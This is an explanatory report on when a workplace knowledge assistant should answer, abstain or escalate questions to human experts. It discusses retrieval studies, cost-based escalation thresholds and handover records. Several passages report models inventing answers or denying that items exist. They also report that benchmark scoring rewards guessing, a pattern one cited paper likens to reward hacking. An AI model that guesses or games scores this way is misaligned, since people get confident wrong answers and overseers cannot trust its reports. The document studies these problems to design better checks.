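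The likely cause is that Lee fitted the score only on questions the database could answer, whereas all 13 wrong answers in the test were to questions that called for a clarification or an abstention. The test was small and used synthetic data, and one person wrote the questions, the labels and the software, but the first problem follows from the design and would arise with real data too.

A knowledge assistant could easily have the same problem. If it shows only replies that pass the sufficiency and support checks, a score built from those checks will be high for both "5 days" and "10 days". To distinguish the two answers, the score needs information the checks didn't use, such as the age of the source.

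### What models do when the answer is missing

The most direct test is to ask questions that the documents can't answer. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) reports such a test of 27 language models, using a wiki about the video game Minecraft. The document store contained the wiki's pages as of 31 March 2025. A language model wrote 700 questions that the store could answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented only later. The researchers reviewed the 300 against the old pages and found no signs that the tested models had learned the new facts in training.

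One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, replying that the passages did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, invented a figure of 8. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points.

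Thakur and colleagues call the Qwen reply a *premise denial*, meaning an unsupported claim that something named in the question does not exist. They don't count this as an abstention, even if the claim is true, because a thing's absence from the available documents doesn't prove that it doesn't exist.

They ran each model without retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with up to two further searches when the model judged the passages insufficient. Thirteen models ran both with and without "thinking", the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer, which made 40 configurations. The table gives the averages in per cent.

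| Result | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged missing knowledge, unanswerable questions | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Premise denials, unanswerable questions | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Accuracy, answerable questions | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

A single search helped models recognize unanswerable questions in 38 of the 40 configurations, probably because they could detect that the passages lacked the fact. Models still failed to flag the gap on more than 40% of unanswerable questions. Further searches significantly reduced correct abstention in 30 configurations and added less than one percentage point of accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but with more searches it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

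Other changes meant to improve retrieval also reduced correct abstention. It fell when the search returned ten passages instead of five, and it fell for all 12 models tested when the software rewrote the question for the search and reordered the results. The experiment can't separate the effect of searching again from the effect of giving the model more text. Either way, an organisation that changes its search should repeat its test with unanswerable questions, because a test of accuracy alone could miss a drop in correct abstention.

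Larger models gave more accurate answers, but neither newer nor larger models reliably abstained more often. Models differed widely. With one search, Gemma 4 31B reported that information was missing on 83.3% of unanswerable questions and still attempted 95.7% of answerable ones. Qwen3-Next reported missing information on only 13.0% of unanswerable questions.

Training models to abstain made them abstain more often on unanswerable questions, but also on answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B, which was trained this way, abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. *CalibraRL* also reports that its model abstained on some questions that it answered correctly in most of its other attempts. An abstention is therefore only weak evidence that the documents lack the answer.

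Premise denial could be especially harmful in the leave case. If an employee asks about the country exception and the model hasn't received the document that contains it, the model may reply that the company has no such rule. The employee would probably have asked HR if the model had said it didn't know, but the denial gives them a reason not to.

A game wiki is very different from a company's document store: the test has no access restrictions, and its unanswerable questions concern new features, not rules that have replaced older ones. The commercial models were small, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and language models judged the replies, though the judge matched the human majority on 96% of a sample of 70. The models were also not told in the prompt that the game might contain items newer than those in the documents. Adding that warning might reduce premise denials, and an organisation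 could easily try an equivalent for its own policies. The percentages won't transfer to a workplace, but it is worth checking whether further searches have the same effect there.

### When the sources disagree

Models also seem to rarely abstain when the evidence is contradictory. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky generated records for 480 invented people in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026). The records came from five kinds of source, including plans, self-reports and device logs. Each kind distorts the facts differently; plans, for instance, tend to overstate how much someone will exercise. The models could answer or skip each question. GPT-5.4 skipped roughly 5–8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 fewer than 2%, and DeepSeek V3.2 none. Skipping improved the accuracy of the remaining answers by less than two percentage points.

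A statistical method that had learned from labelled examples how each source errs did much better. It was right on 80.3% of questions when it had to answer all of them, and on 85.3% when it answered only the 78.3% where its confidence was highest. The best language model reached 71.0% while answering 95.4%. The comparison favours the statistical method because the language models had no such training, and a handful of examples in the prompt narrowed the gap for GPT-5.4. But the result suggests that an organisation could gain by recording which of its sources tend to be wrong. If corrections show that the managers' handbook often lags behind HR policy, the software can use that record when the two conflict. Without it, the model can use only the wording of the passages.

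What a model learned in training can also conflict with the documents. *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates separately whether the model would be right from memory and whether it would be right from the retrieved passages, and abstains if neither looks reliable. The method needs access to the model's internal state, which many commercial services don't offer, and the paper tests it only on small models. For a question about company leave, memory is rarely more reliable than the documents, so the important case to detect is when both are unreliable. A system that only chooses between the two will miss it.

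### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, as in an exam with no deductions for wrong answers.

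Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. Model B guesses, gets 6 of them right and scores 76, so it ranks higher despite giving 24 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, model A would still have 70 and model B would have 52. If a wrong answer loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c), which is 50% for a one-point deduction and 90% for a nine-point deduction.

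Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, also give a statistical reason why errors arise before any such scoring. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers tune models to do well on benchmarks that penalise abstention. The researchers therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. They think adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh the existing benchmarks.

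The argument explains why a model might guess even when its own probabilities indicate doubt, but not how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes without separating them by experiment. Its own experiments, offered as a complement, compare questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The right fix depends on the cause. If a model detects that the passages lack the answer and guesses anyway, different rewards or instructions may stop it. If it can't detect the gap, it needs either a separate check that the passages contain enough information or better training in recognising when they don't.

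*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that training with a fixed penalty for errors builds a single attitude to risk into the model. A company, however, might accept an answer about meeting rooms at 70% confidence but want 95% for one about a security incident. An earlier attempt to train a model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt did not produce distinct behaviour at different targets, and this paper proposes a method intended to do so. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and instead describes the rewards and penalties in the prompt.

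Organisations that buy a model can't alter its training, but they can choose how they compare products. If they count only correct answers, they will tend to choose a model that guesses when it doesn't know. Deducting points for wrong answers and including questions their documents can't answer would favour a model that abstains when it should.

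## When should a question go to a person instead of being answered?

Whether the assistant should answer depends on how serious a mistake would be, how much an expert's time costs, and how often the expert is wrong too, as well as on the assistant's confidence score.

### Weighing a wrong answer against an expert's time

Let p be the chance that the assistant's answer is right, and L the average loss, in pounds, when an asker receives a wrong answer. If the assistant answers, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If the question goes to an expert, the organisation pays h for the expert's time, and the expert is wrong with probability e, so the expected cost is h + eL. Escalation is cheaper when

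h + eL < (1 − p)L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the rule. Escalate when

p < 1 − e − h/L

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose the expert is wrong 3% of the time and spends ten minutes on a question, which costs £12 at £72 an hour. If a wrong answer costs £400, perhaps because an employee books a trip around leave days they don't have, h/L is 0.03 and the threshold is 94%. If a wrong answer costs £20, h/L is 0.6 and the threshold is 37%.

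An assistant that is 80% likely to be right should escalate a question to an expert if a wrong answer would cost £400, but answer it if a wrong answer would cost £20. In the £400 case, answering has an expected loss of £80, while escalating has an expected cost of £24 (£12 for the expert's time and £12 for the expert's possible mistakes). In the £20 case, the expected loss from answering is £4, and the expected cost of escalating is £12.60.

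In this example, the threshold never rises above 97%, however large the loss, because the expert can be wrong too. If a wrong answer costs less than about £12.37, the threshold falls below zero and escalation is never worth the money.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces rules of this kind to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed a "reject option" that lets a pattern-recognition system decline to classify an item when its best guess isn't likely enough to be right. In Chow's version, a rejection carries a fixed penalty, whatever happens to the item next. Chow's version is therefore the rule above with e set to zero.

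### What the rule assumes

The rule works only if p is calibrated. Suppose an assistant reports 95% confidence on answers that are right only 75% of the time. If a wrong answer would cost £400, 95% is above the threshold, so the assistant answers. The real expected loss is £100, about four times the cost of escalation.

The organisation also has to know L. Few will know it precisely, but a rough estimate is usually enough. If L is between £200 and £800, the threshold is between 91% and 95.5%. The threshold moves much more for small losses, from 17% at £15 to 57% at £30, but a poor choice there wastes only a few pounds per question.

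The error rate e must be the experts' error rate on the questions they receive, which are probably harder than average because the assistant was unsure about them. If experts get 10% of these questions wrong rather than 3%, the threshold for a £400 question falls from 94% to 87%.

Finally, the rule assumes that someone is available. If an employee has to wait until the next day and loses £8 of working time, the organisation should add the £8 to h. At £20 per escalation, the threshold for a £400 question is 92%, and £20 questions never go to an expert.

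### When experts know some subjects better than others

A single error rate for a specialist hides differences between subjects. Suppose an HR specialist is wrong on 1% of leave questions but on 30% of questions about tax on benefits. If a wrong answer costs £400, the assistant needs to be at least 96% likely to be right to answer a leave question, but only 67% for a tax question. If it is 90% likely to be right on both, the leave question should go to the specialist, and the assistant should answer the tax question unless someone who knows tax is available.

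A technique called learning to defer makes this comparison from data. In a 2020 paper, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag train a classifier that can either answer a case or hand it to an expert. Each training example includes the case, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The training favours handing over cases the expert got right, so the classifier learns which kinds of case the expert handles better than it does.

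For a knowledge assistant, the main obstacle is the data. The organisation would need experts' answers to many questions, including those the assistant normally answers itself, and someone would have to check which were right. The data would also go out of date when a specialist left. It is simpler to estimate e separately for each subject and use those figures in the rule.

### The risk–coverage curve

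An organisation can also set the threshold from test results. It collects the assistant's answers to questions with known answers and sorts them by confidence. For each possible threshold, it calculates the coverage, which is the share of questions the assistant answers itself, and the risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. If more confident answers are more often correct, the risk falls as the assistant answers fewer questions.

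The table shows an invented test of 1,000 questions. It assumes that each question sent to an expert costs £12 and that experts get 3% of them wrong. The last column divides the cost of the escalations added since the row above by the number of errors they prevent.

| Coverage | Wrong answers from the assistant | Risk | Errors overall, including experts' | Cost per additional error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
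| 100% | 95 | 9.5% | 9.5% | – |
| 85% | 35 | 4.1% | 4.0% | £32 |
| 70% | 20 | 2.9% | 2.9% | £171 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.0% | 2.5% | £600 |
| 0% | 0 | – | 3.0% | none avoided |

If a wrong answer costs £400, the organisation should reduce coverage to 70%, since avoiding each additional error costs £171. It should not reduce coverage further to 50%, because avoiding each additional error would then cost £600. Sending every question to experts would produce more errors than sending half, because the experts are wrong more often than the assistant is on its most confident answers.

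The average risk can mislead someone choosing a threshold because it hides the higher error rate among the least certain answers. At 85% coverage, 4.1% of the assistant's answers are wrong, but among the 150 least certain of those answers, 15 (10%) are wrong. The cost rule would send those 150 answers to an expert.

This method works even with poorly calibrated scores, as long as they rank the answers well, because the organisation takes the cut-off from the test results instead of calculating it from costs.

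### How much expert time a threshold uses

Suppose the assistant receives 2,000 questions a day and answers 85% of them. The other 300 go to experts, and at ten minutes each they take 50 hours a day. If each expert can spend six hours a day on questions, the organisation needs nine experts. If the assistant answered only 70%, the experts' work would double to 100 hours a day and the organisation would need 17.

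Even nine people may not be enough, because questions don't arrive evenly. In a simple textbook model of a queue, questions reach a single expert at random times and take ten minutes each to answer on average, though some take much longer. The average wait before the expert starts on a question is 10 × u / (1 − u) minutes, where u is the share of the expert's time spent answering questions. The wait is 10 minutes when the expert is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 80%, 90 minutes at 90% and over three hours at 95%. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but they also climb steeply as the team approaches full capacity.

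If escalated questions need more expert time than is available, the backlog keeps growing. With 40 hours of expert time a day instead of 50, experts can answer 240 questions, and another 60 join the backlog each day. After five days the backlog is 300 questions, more than a full day's work for the whole team. Some employees will give up waiting and act on a guess, so the organisation spends time escalating their questions without getting the benefit.

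The organisation can hire more experts or lower the thresholds until about 240 questions a day reach its experts. Lowering every threshold by the same amount would be a mistake, because experts should take the questions for which escalation saves the most per minute of their time. Escalating a question saves (1 − p − e)L in expected losses, before the cost of that time.

For example, suppose the assistant is 90% likely to be right about a £400 question and 30% likely to be right about a £20 question. Escalating the first saves £28 and escalating the second saves £13.40. Each escalation costs £12, so both are worth sending. When experts' time is short, the £400 question should go first, even though the assistant is much more confident about it. A single confidence threshold for all subjects would prioritise the £20 question instead.

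Raising h in the rule has the same effect. If h is £20 instead of £12, the £400 question still goes to an expert but the £20 question doesn't. If h has to stay well above the actual cost of an expert's time to keep the queue under control, hiring another expert would probably pay for itself. The assistant can abstain and link to the policy instead of guessing at the questions that don't go to an expert.

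### How much review different models need

Two models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One audit question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems could look up records and policies. They had to answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" and state their confidence.

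The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system. Their target was 76% accuracy, counting both the answers the system kept and those that went to a reviewer, but they aimed for 81% to leave a margin. They then applied each threshold unchanged to the other half of the cases. A system passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval was at least 76%. The table gives results for eight of the systems, in per cent.

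| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Accuracy with review | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7 | 21.3 | 84.3 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 22.4 | 83.9 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7 | 10.9 | 76.2 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 82.8 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5 | 29.6 | 85.6 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 100.0 | 90.0 | Only with every case reviewed |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4 | 61.9 | 87.4 | Yes |
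| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4 | 33.9 | 80.9 | Yes |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. The difference came from their confidence scores. On the half of cases where each model was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so an organisation can't use an accuracy ranking to choose a model for escalation.

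Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five different values across the test, so the only threshold that met the target was the one that sent every case to a reviewer. Qwen had the best-ordered scores of all 16, but its nearest workable threshold went well past the target, which explains much of its heavy review. The shares in the table are therefore a rough guide, and Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

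No clinician reviewed any of the cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no threshold could lift accuracy above 90%. Under that assumption, an average of 53% of cases went to review across all systems and targets. The average rose to 76% when reviewers were assumed to be right 80% of the time. An accuracy target of 76% still allows nearly one wrong verdict in four, which few employers would accept for questions about pay or leave.

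### Testing a rule before release

A threshold that worked well in one test may have done so by luck. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose a way to check this before a rule is used. Experts mark a sample of the answers that each candidate rule would send out without review. A statistical test then approves a rule only if the marks are strong evidence that its error rate is below a limit the organisation has chosen. The organisation uses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If the test approves no rule, every question goes to a person.

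The test of this method used 8,495 questions about company financial reports. GPT-5.4 mini wrote each answer, and a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, scored it and suggested corrections, for up to ten rounds. The candidate rules differed in the score they required (0.90, 0.95 or 1.00) and the number of rounds they allowed. The limit was a 5% error rate among released answers, and the method allows at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule that exceeds that limit.

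For comparison, Cho and Sun tested fixed rules that release an answer after three or five high scores in a row, with no expert marking. The table gives results on 1,000 questions not used to choose a rule. The figures for the approved rules are averages over 30 repetitions.

| Rule | Questions answered without review | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after 1,000 expert marks | 2.5% | 1.2% |
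| Approved after 3,000 expert marks | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| Approved after 5,000 expert marks | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Three scores of at least 0.90 in a row | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Five scores of at least 0.95 in a row | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three scores of 1.00 in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

The averages for the approved rules don't show that the result was all-or-nothing. With 1,000 marks, the test approved no rule in 27 of the 30 repetitions. In the other three, it approved a rule that releases the first answer to score 1.00 within ten rounds, which handles about 25% of questions. With 5,000 marks, it chose the same rule in 29 repetitions. The additional marking made it far more likely that the organisation could show that a good rule was safe, but didn't improve the assistant itself.

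The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because none of the fixed rules releases an answer after a single perfect score. An organisation that happened to pick that rule without any marking would have had the same 25% coverage and 1.2% error rate, but it wouldn't have known the error rate.

The method needs so many marks partly because it tests 30 rules at once and a strict rule releases few answers to mark. An organisation that chooses one rule in advance needs far fewer. If experts check 45 randomly chosen answers that the rule would release and find no errors, the organisation can be 90% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If they find one error, they need to check 77 answers in total for the same confidence.

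On 1,676 harder questions, no rule passed the test at the 5% limit in any repetition, even with 800 marks. Only about 1.5% of the answers released by the strictest rule were wrong, so it would have been safe, but the marks weren't enough to prove that. When Cho and Sun relaxed the limit to 10%, the strictest rule passed in 22 of 30 repetitions.

Cho and Sun graded the answers in this study against the test set's answer key, with corrections from the financial reports, rather than asking working experts to judge them. The guarantee also depends on the models and the mix of questions staying the same. A new leave policy can make a knowledge assistant's reliable answer wrong overnight, so the organisation would have to repeat the check after major changes to its documents or software.

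### Are people better where the model is unsure?

Escalation helps only if the person is more likely than the assistant to be right on the questions escalated. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* by comparing GPT-5 mini with more than 420 people recruited online. The questions came from public tests of knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and the detection of deception.

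GPT-5 mini answered 68.9% of the 952 questions in the final comparison correctly, and a majority vote of the people was right on 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between their answers by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule could have raised accuracy only to about 78%.

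On the 122 questions in the study where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while individual people were right 28.4% of the time. With these figures, the escalation rule never sends a question to a person, even if the person's time is free, because the threshold is at most 28.4%, below the model's accuracy. Still, people got some questions right that the model got wrong. Always choosing correctly between the model's answer and the human majority's would have raised accuracy to 53.3%, but the confidence scores couldn't identify which answer to trust.

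The study shows that a low score from the model is no evidence that a person will do better. However, the participants were members of the public rather than specialists, and many of the questions were puzzles or advanced science, so the results don't mean that an HR department should stop taking questions. An organisation should measure its experts' error rate on escalated questions and use that figure in its escalation rule.

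### Why the model shouldn't apply the rule itself

One way to decide when a question should go to a person would be to tell the model what an expert's time costs and let it choose. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make this decision. Seven openly available models were given 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could either answer each one or consult an expert. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy, a fee and a penalty for waiting. A correct answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert.

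The best policy is to consult the expert when the model's chance of being right is lower than the expert's accuracy minus the penalties for consulting. This is the escalation rule with the loss from a wrong answer set to one point. At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, the model scored at most −0.5 points even when the expert was correct, but 0 if it answered wrongly without the expert. Consulting was therefore always a mistake, yet the seven models did it on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

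The models also largely ignored the expert's accuracy. When consultation was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the best policy would have increased requests for help by 42 to 72 percentage points. The models' actual changes ranged from a 4-point decrease to a 6-point increase. They could read and compare the numbers, but when they had to combine accuracy and cost to choose the better action, they were right on only 58.5% to 69% of trials.

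In another experiment, ordinary software was much better than the models at deciding when to pass a question on. Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions or passed them to a larger model that acted as the expert. The researchers kept all the answers the same and changed only whether the model or a simple program applying the rule chose between them. The program scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models. It did as well with a single average accuracy for each model as with a confidence score for each question, so even a crude estimate of p can be useful.

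Most of the models were small, and the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning. A wider test of 46 models included commercial ones, and 16 of the 46 clearly asked for help more than half the time at the highest cost. These models asked too often, whereas the models given conflicting personal records in the previous section almost never declined to answer. A prompt such as "ask HR if you are unsure" could therefore lead a model to ask too often or too rarely. It is safer to have the model supply an answer and a score, and have separate software compare the score with the threshold.

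### Questions that should always go to a person

Some questions should go to a person whatever the score, because the score doesn't reflect every kind of error. In the leave case, the hidden exception doesn't lower the score, so no threshold will catch the wrong answer to an employee in the excepted country. A rule based on who is asking can prevent that answer by sending every carry-over question from staff in that country to HR, without showing anyone the restricted document.

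Very large losses are another reason to send a question to a person. If a wrong answer about a legal deadline could cost £100,000, the threshold is just under 97%, so the rule would let the assistant answer at 98% confidence. That is the right choice only if the assistant's actual error rate is 2% and the expert's is 3%. Confirming such a small difference would take well over a thousand graded answers, and an organisation may receive only a few dozen of these questions a year. If the organisation can't tell whether the assistant or the expert is more reliable, it has good reason to prefer a person who can investigate further and take responsibility for the answer.

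An average can also hide rare but severe failures. Chatrath and colleagues therefore allow organisations to add a separate limit on these, such as a cap on the probability of a particular event or on the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. But in a test of 375 cases, the worst 1% is about four cases, which is too few to support a decision. A fixed rule is therefore easier to defend for the most serious subjects.

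Other questions have no answer in any document because someone has to make a decision. An employee who asks to carry over eight days because of a bereavement is requesting an exception to the policy. The assistant can correctly reply that the limit is five, but only a manager or HR can grant the other three. The same applies to complaints, disputes and requests for approval. In these cases p has no clear meaning, because there is no correct answer until someone with the authority decides.

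The software has to recognise these questions before the assistant replies, but they can look routine. "Does the conduct policy cover comments about someone's appearance?" could be a request for information or the start of a harassment complaint. A list of forbidden keywords would miss it. The organisation should define broad subject categories, test them with indirectly worded questions, and let any user reach a person on request.

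A broad list will send some harmless questions to experts. If it catches 2% of 2,000 questions a day, experts will have 40 to answer, which is nearly seven hours of work. The organisation should set this time aside before calculating how many other questions its experts can take. Otherwise, on a busy day, a harassment complaint could wait behind dozens of questions about expenses.

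## What should the expert receive, and what happens to the expert's answer?

Before sending a question to an expert, the software should check whether the asker could resolve the difficulty. An employee who typed only "leave" can say in a few seconds whether they meant annual or parental leave, while ten minutes of an expert's time cost £12 in the earlier example.

### Asking the asker first

A clarifying question from the software helps if the possible meanings of an employee's question have different answers and the employee knows which meaning is right. Asking the employee which of two policies is in force doesn't help, because that is what the employee needs to find out. The software also shouldn't ask for facts the organisation already holds, such as the country where the employee works.

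Clarifying questions can make people less careful with the answer that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people recommendations for everyday choices such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three recommendations beside a written brief, and two of the three broke a requirement in the brief. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves was recommended one they could fit, but it would take two weeks to arrive and the brief allowed only one week.

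| Result | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where the person named the fault | 38% | 30% |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. Some of the extra acceptance was also reasonable, because the software matched recommendations to the preferences people had just given, while the other group got randomly chosen ones. But people who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a better-fitting answer, and participants' choices had no real consequences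 for them.

An employee who has just picked "annual leave" from a list may therefore accept "10 days" more readily, even though that choice did not confirm the policy. Zheng and colleagues suggest that software should run extra checks on the parts of an answer that it asked the user about. Here, it could check whether a newer leave policy exists.

The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on askers to escalate their own doubts. After the researchers explained each fault, some participants said they had suspected a problem but hadn't identified it. These participants had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing. Employees who feel only vaguely uneasy about an answer will probably often fail to press an "ask a person" button.

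### The handover record

When a question needs a person, the expert should be able to start from what the system found instead of repeating the search. The design by Jerry and colleagues records which signals triggered an escalation, which part of the text they concern and which role has to resolve it. An expert answering a colleague's question also needs the question in the asker's own words, because if the model misread it, its summary will repeat the mistake.

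The table shows a record for an employee in the country with the exception. The previous section proposed a rule that sends all such questions to HR.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question as typed | "Got 8 days leave left, how many can I take into next year?" |
| Clarification | The employee chose "annual leave" from a list |
| Reason for escalation | Fixed rule: carry-over questions from this country go to HR, whatever the confidence score |
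| Passages found | 2024 policy: 10 days. 2026 policy: 5 days. Links to both |
| Conflict or gap | The two policies disagree, and the 2024 policy has no end date. A country document that the employee can't open may also apply (visible to HR only) |
| Draft | DRAFT, NOT SENT: "5 days carry over to next year." |
| Urgency | The employee plans to book flights on Friday 16 October |
| Reply due | Noon on Wednesday 14 October, from the HR leave team |

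The entry on the conflict or gap probably saves the most time, because it points HR straight to the exception. It also needs the most care, because if the record went to a general help-desk queue, everyone working there would learn about the restricted document. The software should therefore apply the recipient's permissions to the record too. The documents don't show when the employee wants to travel, so the employee has to say how urgent the question is.

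A shorter format may be enough for simple gaps. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for messages between people and AI agents, gives an example set in an invented company of 500 people. The company's assistant can't find out whether parental leave covers adoption, so it asks HR to choose between "the same", "different" and "case by case". Someone in HR taps an option in about thirty seconds, and the software saves the answer for the next person who asks. However, the three options leave no room for a condition such as length of service. If the existing policy doesn't address adoption, the person who answers is also making a rule rather than reporting one, and needs the authority to do so.

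### Should the expert see the draft?

A draft saves typing, but it may bias the expert towards its answer (see the next section). In the record above, the draft's answer of "5 days" agrees with the current policy, so an HR worker who doesn't know about the exception could easily approve it.

The reply buttons can add to the bias. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...*, studied CataractBot, a WhatsApp assistant for people having cataract surgery at an eye hospital in Bangalore. Over 24 weeks, 318 patients and people accompanying them sent 1,992 messages, and five doctors and two coordinators checked the answers. A doctor received the question, the assistant's answer and some details about the patient, and had to say whether the answer was accurate and complete. Because "Yes" took one tap and "No" meant writing a correction, a busy doctor had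 a reason to tap "Yes" when an answer was nearly right.

One remedy is to show the expert the question and the passages first, and open the draft only after the expert has entered an answer. This loses most of the time savings from the draft, so it makes sense mainly when a mistake would be serious. For other questions, the software can put the conflict or gap above the draft and make rejecting the draft as easy as accepting it, for instance by allowing a reply as short as "No, 10 is the old limit."

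Someone then has to turn that note into a reply. CataractBot's language model merged each correction with its first answer and sent the result to the patient without showing it to the doctor again. The researchers checked 60 of these replies, and the model had used the correction properly in all of them. With a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%. An organisation can avoid this risk by sending the expert's own words to the asker.

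### Finding the expert and telling the asker

The document's content owner is usually the right person to ask, since they can correct the document as well as answer. If nobody owns it, software can look for people who have answered similar questions. Stack Overflow, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, sells organisations a private version called Stack Internal. Stack Overflow's *MCP Server Use Cases*, a help page on connecting AI agents to Stack Internal, describes a tool that recommends experts based on the answers they have posted, the votes they have received and other activity. If a subject has no activity yet, the tool recommends nobody.

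Past activity is an imperfect guide to who should answer. The employee with the most answers about leave may have moved to another team, and a well-informed colleague may have no authority to interpret HR policy. Sending the question to a team with a named deputy is safer. CataractBot also sent a question to a second doctor if the first hadn't replied within three hours, and it reminded both after six hours.

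The doctors could pass a question to a coordinator if the software had sent it to the wrong person. Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 questions that experts had redirected and found that the software had classified every one correctly, but doctors were delegating simple medical questions to the coordinators. The number of redirected questions is therefore a poor measure of routing errors, though it may show that experts are getting questions they consider too basic.

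Experts also often overlooked questions about one patient's circumstances, because answering them wouldn't add to the document store or reduce later work. Those questions are often the ones that most need a person to answer them. In a company, HR could likewise overlook a request to carry over extra leave days after a bereavement if managers judge HR by how many answers it adds to the store.

Patients had the assistant's answer, marked as unverified, while they waited for a doctor. The software later told them either that an expert had confirmed it or that a correction was coming. This works when people can safely wait before acting on the answer. An employee about to book flights might not wait, so the assistant should withhold the draft and send a message such as "HR is checking your carry-over limit and will reply by noon on Wednesday. Please don't book around these days yet." The message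 shouldn't mention the restricted document. If HR misses the deadline, the software should alert the deputy and give the employee a new time.

### Storing the answer

An expert's reply in an email helps one person, and the next employee with the same question also has to wait. But copying every reply into the document store can cause new errors. If HR tells the employee in the excepted country how many days the exception allows, and the software saves this as a general answer about leave, the saved answer would disclose the exception to everyone and give most of them the wrong number.

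Xu and colleagues recommend storing access rules with each entry in the document store. An answer based on a restricted document should have the same restrictions. The entry also needs to record whom the answer applies to, which document supports it, who owns it and when someone last checked it. Correcting the policy itself is often better, because a separate answer is one more text to keep up to date.

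At the eye hospital, a senior surgeon decided which corrected answers to store. *CataractBot* (2024), the system's design paper, describes how the surgeon received a spreadsheet of corrected answers at 8 p.m. each day, chose the ones that would hold for other patients, and edited them where necessary. Overnight, the software added them to a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) that the model was instructed to prioritise. During the 24-week deployment, the surgeon rejected 85 of 290 entries and edited 104 of the 205 accepted. Only about a third of the entries went in unchanged, so this second check considerably changed what the assistant would later retrieve.

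The share of answers that experts rated accurate and complete rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. The growing store probably explains part of the rise. But there was no comparison group, and the doctors may have become more willing to tap "Yes" over time. The store also began to fill with repeated entries and conflicting advice from different doctors.

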